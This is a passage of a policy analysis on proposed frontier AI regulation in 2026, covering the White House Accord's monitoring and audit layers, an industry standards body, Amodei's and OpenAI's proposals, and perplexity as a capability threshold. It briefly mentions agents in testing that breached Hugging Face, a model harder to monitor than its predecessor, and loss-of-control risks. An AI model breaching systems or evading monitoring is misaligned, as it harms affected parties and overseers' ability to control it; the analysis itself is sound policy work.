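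The deleted ban also set no numerical threshold. A developer could not have known in advance how a court would interpret "unreasonable", but the state could have challenged the release itself, even if the developer had followed its own policy. Under the amended law, a developer can comply by publishing a lax threshold and following it.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. By April 2026, Anthropic had reached annualised revenue of $30 billion, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. A European fine of 3% would cost it about 11 days' revenue.

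A law that enforces published promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will have one document for the law and another for what they really intend to do.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

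- it monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord contains no release criterion. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. If a company designed a classifier to stop 90% of dangerous requests and the auditor confirmed that it did, the company would pass the audit, even if the model was capable enough to need a classifier that stopped 99.9%.

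Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, adds that the 308-word text has no deadlines or penalties, and that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The signatories promised to meet and establish common standards, and agreed that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

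### The standards body the companies are planning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already begun work on a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the working name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

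The joint AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would turn the companies' safety pledges into specific, testable standards and help developers check models before release. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) reports that the founders had not decided whether the body would test models itself. People involved in the plan reportedly doubted that CAISI, the US government's testing office, had the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models.

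The founders are modeling their AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and hears appeals. Most brokers who deal with the public also have to join FINRA. An AI body with voluntary membership and no agency above it would have much less power over a company that disagreed with it. The companies have not announced what a model would have to achieve to pass, or what would happen to a member that released a model that had failed.

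### What Amodei wants the law to require

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. It would give the government the power to block a release, and also to block the training of a model or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. His five principles are:

- companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally;
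- government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models;
- outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees;
- a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models;
- regulators can stop the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

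A threshold that applies only at release comes too late for some dangers. The agents that breached Hugging Face were still in testing, and a thief can steal a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

Embedded evaluators would help regulators find out what happens before release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let such evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

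The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Researchers could study a new model before it began to influence its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027. The wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delays do not simply add up over several generations, because a company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

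He also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close that loophole, though somebody would still have to define "significantly".

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, with an exemption for safety research. Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks, which he considers worthwhile, partly because it gives the company practice. By the same method, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would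 postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues during the delay.

Turning these principles into law may be difficult. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft was based on the company's June framework and that Anthropic was still working out whether newer ideas, such as those on pacing, could be turned into legal text. Mowshowitz considered the draft unacceptable even as a compromise.

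### What Altman and Brockman proposed

A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's shorter proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It sets out two principles for shared standards: there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

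Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even for a model that behaved exactly as its developers wanted, because people may be unable to control a model far beyond their understanding. They would raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They do not say who would enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

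Passing the first threshold would depend on monitorability. This is a sensible place to start, because a developer that cannot tell what a model is doing will also struggle to check the other safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Altman and Brockman did not say how well monitors would have to work.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model makes its predictions by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

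Suppose that in a passage of three tokens, the model had given the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so it is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

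perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

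Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that nobody crosses until the industry reaches some concrete milestone in monitoring. He did not set the limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it are all unspecified.

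One clear advantage of perplexity over the computing thresholds in European and Californian law is that it would reflect improvements from more efficient training. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a future model could be more dangerous than today's and still be trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies, because each one trains and tests on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A shared set of texts would help, but it would have to stay secret, because a company could lower its score by training on it.

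Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one company's system splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80, the second's is 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. That difference is as large as the one between OpenAI's recent models and GPT-3.5. Dividing the total uncertainty by characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, though not the differences in data.

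Another of Pachocki's caveats is more serious for a safety limit. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It misses what later training adds, such as the ability to reason in steps before answering, which makes models far more capable but does not lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

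Pachocki also notes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score may mean a large gain in ability. Developers could therefore use perplexity to decide when to stop and run more tests, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

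### The comparison with aircraft and drugs

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier AI is best compared to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed badly. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

Approval of this kind depends on a test that the regulator trusts. Aviation regulators have a long record of flights, and in 2020 the FDA could set a threshold for vaccines because researchers could count how many people fell ill. An AI regulator has no comparable measure of catastrophic misuse. If Congress gave an agency the FAA's powers over AI, its staff would have the same uncertain evidence that companies have now.

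Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, such as the order against Fable 5, which the government barely explained. Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science is so weak. He would still give the government the power to make them, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risk against their own profits. His argument holds even if officials are no better than companies at reading test results, because officials have less to gain from a release.

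When the evidence is weak, a model's release may depend on whether the developer must prove it safe or the government must prove it dangerous. In Amodei's comparison with aircraft, a model must meet a high standard, so the developer would have to show that it is safe. In his list of proposals, the government may block a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, so officials would have to show that the model is dangerous. If analysts could give only a wide range for a model's risk, and the acceptable limit fell within that range, neither side could prove its case. The developer could then release the model under the second rule but not the first.

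Unlike makers of aircraft and drugs, American carmakers certify their own products, and the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect. A similar system could work for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw within hours, but not for models with publicly released weights.

Even a regulator with good tests relies on the manufacturer's knowledge. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would probably depend on developers even more at first. Embedded evaluators and licensed testers could reduce that dependence, as long as developers could not choose the most lenient tester.

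Speed is another difficulty. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. At that pace, a model would be superseded several times during even a one-year review. An AI regulator would have to approve a company's methods as well as individual models, or decide quickly on less evidence than a drug regulator would want.

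### Who benefits from the rules

Critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would burden their competitors. AI Central reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out rivals through compliance costs. The commentary argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to build the same committees and audit systems from nothing.

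Anthropic responds by proposing to exempt smaller companies. Its June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. This protects ordinary start-ups, but a newcomer trying to build a frontier model would soon pass the spending threshold.

The suspicion of self-interest fits some rules better than others. Audits and board committees are far more expensive for a newcomer, relative to its size, than for an established company. A mandatory wait, or a ban on training past a threshold, mostly restricts the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei's November proposals are therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than the Accord is, though he could still hope to influence how officials set the thresholds.

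In June Amodei proposed limiting officials' shutdown power to four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and protecting companies from political favouritism. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder who accused Amodei of protecting incumbents, overlooks this proposal when he objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Whether the protections would work depends on details that an outline can't settle, such as a company's right to appeal.

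### Tests that change nothing

Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but points out that the leading companies already test their models and use outside testers. A law that only required tests would mostly affect developers that skip them. He also doubts that anyone could write a risk report requirement that a reluctant company could not manipulate, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

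Amodei would let officials block a model after a bad result. Anthropic's framework adds fines that are linked to worldwide revenue and grow with each violation. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Liability is useful when victims can trace a harm to a model and the company can pay, but an epidemic could cost more than any company is worth.

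None of this establishes which results should lead an agency to block a model. Lifland would avoid part of the problem by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure that without judging whether a safeguard was good enough. But the limit would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and researchers could partly make up for it with more efficient methods.

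### Rivals who do not comply

A company that follows a strict standard may lose business to one that doesn't. OpenAI says it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November proposal, argues that if one company broke its voluntary commitments, that would be enough to endanger the public. This is his main argument for a law that would bind every American developer. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

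American law would not bind Chinese developers. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported a declaration in Paris that calls for common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

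Amodei proposes to protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft or copying of models. He puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If Lifland's estimate is right, the proposed wait would use up two months of the lead, or between a sixth and a third of it, before AI research was fully automated, unless the export controls also slowed China. That leaves some room for caution, but Lifland thinks it is far too little, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years. He would pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

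Others want to ban the most dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build such AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. A ban would remove the need to judge each new model's safeguards, but officials would still need a test to identify models people could not control, preferably before their training was finished.
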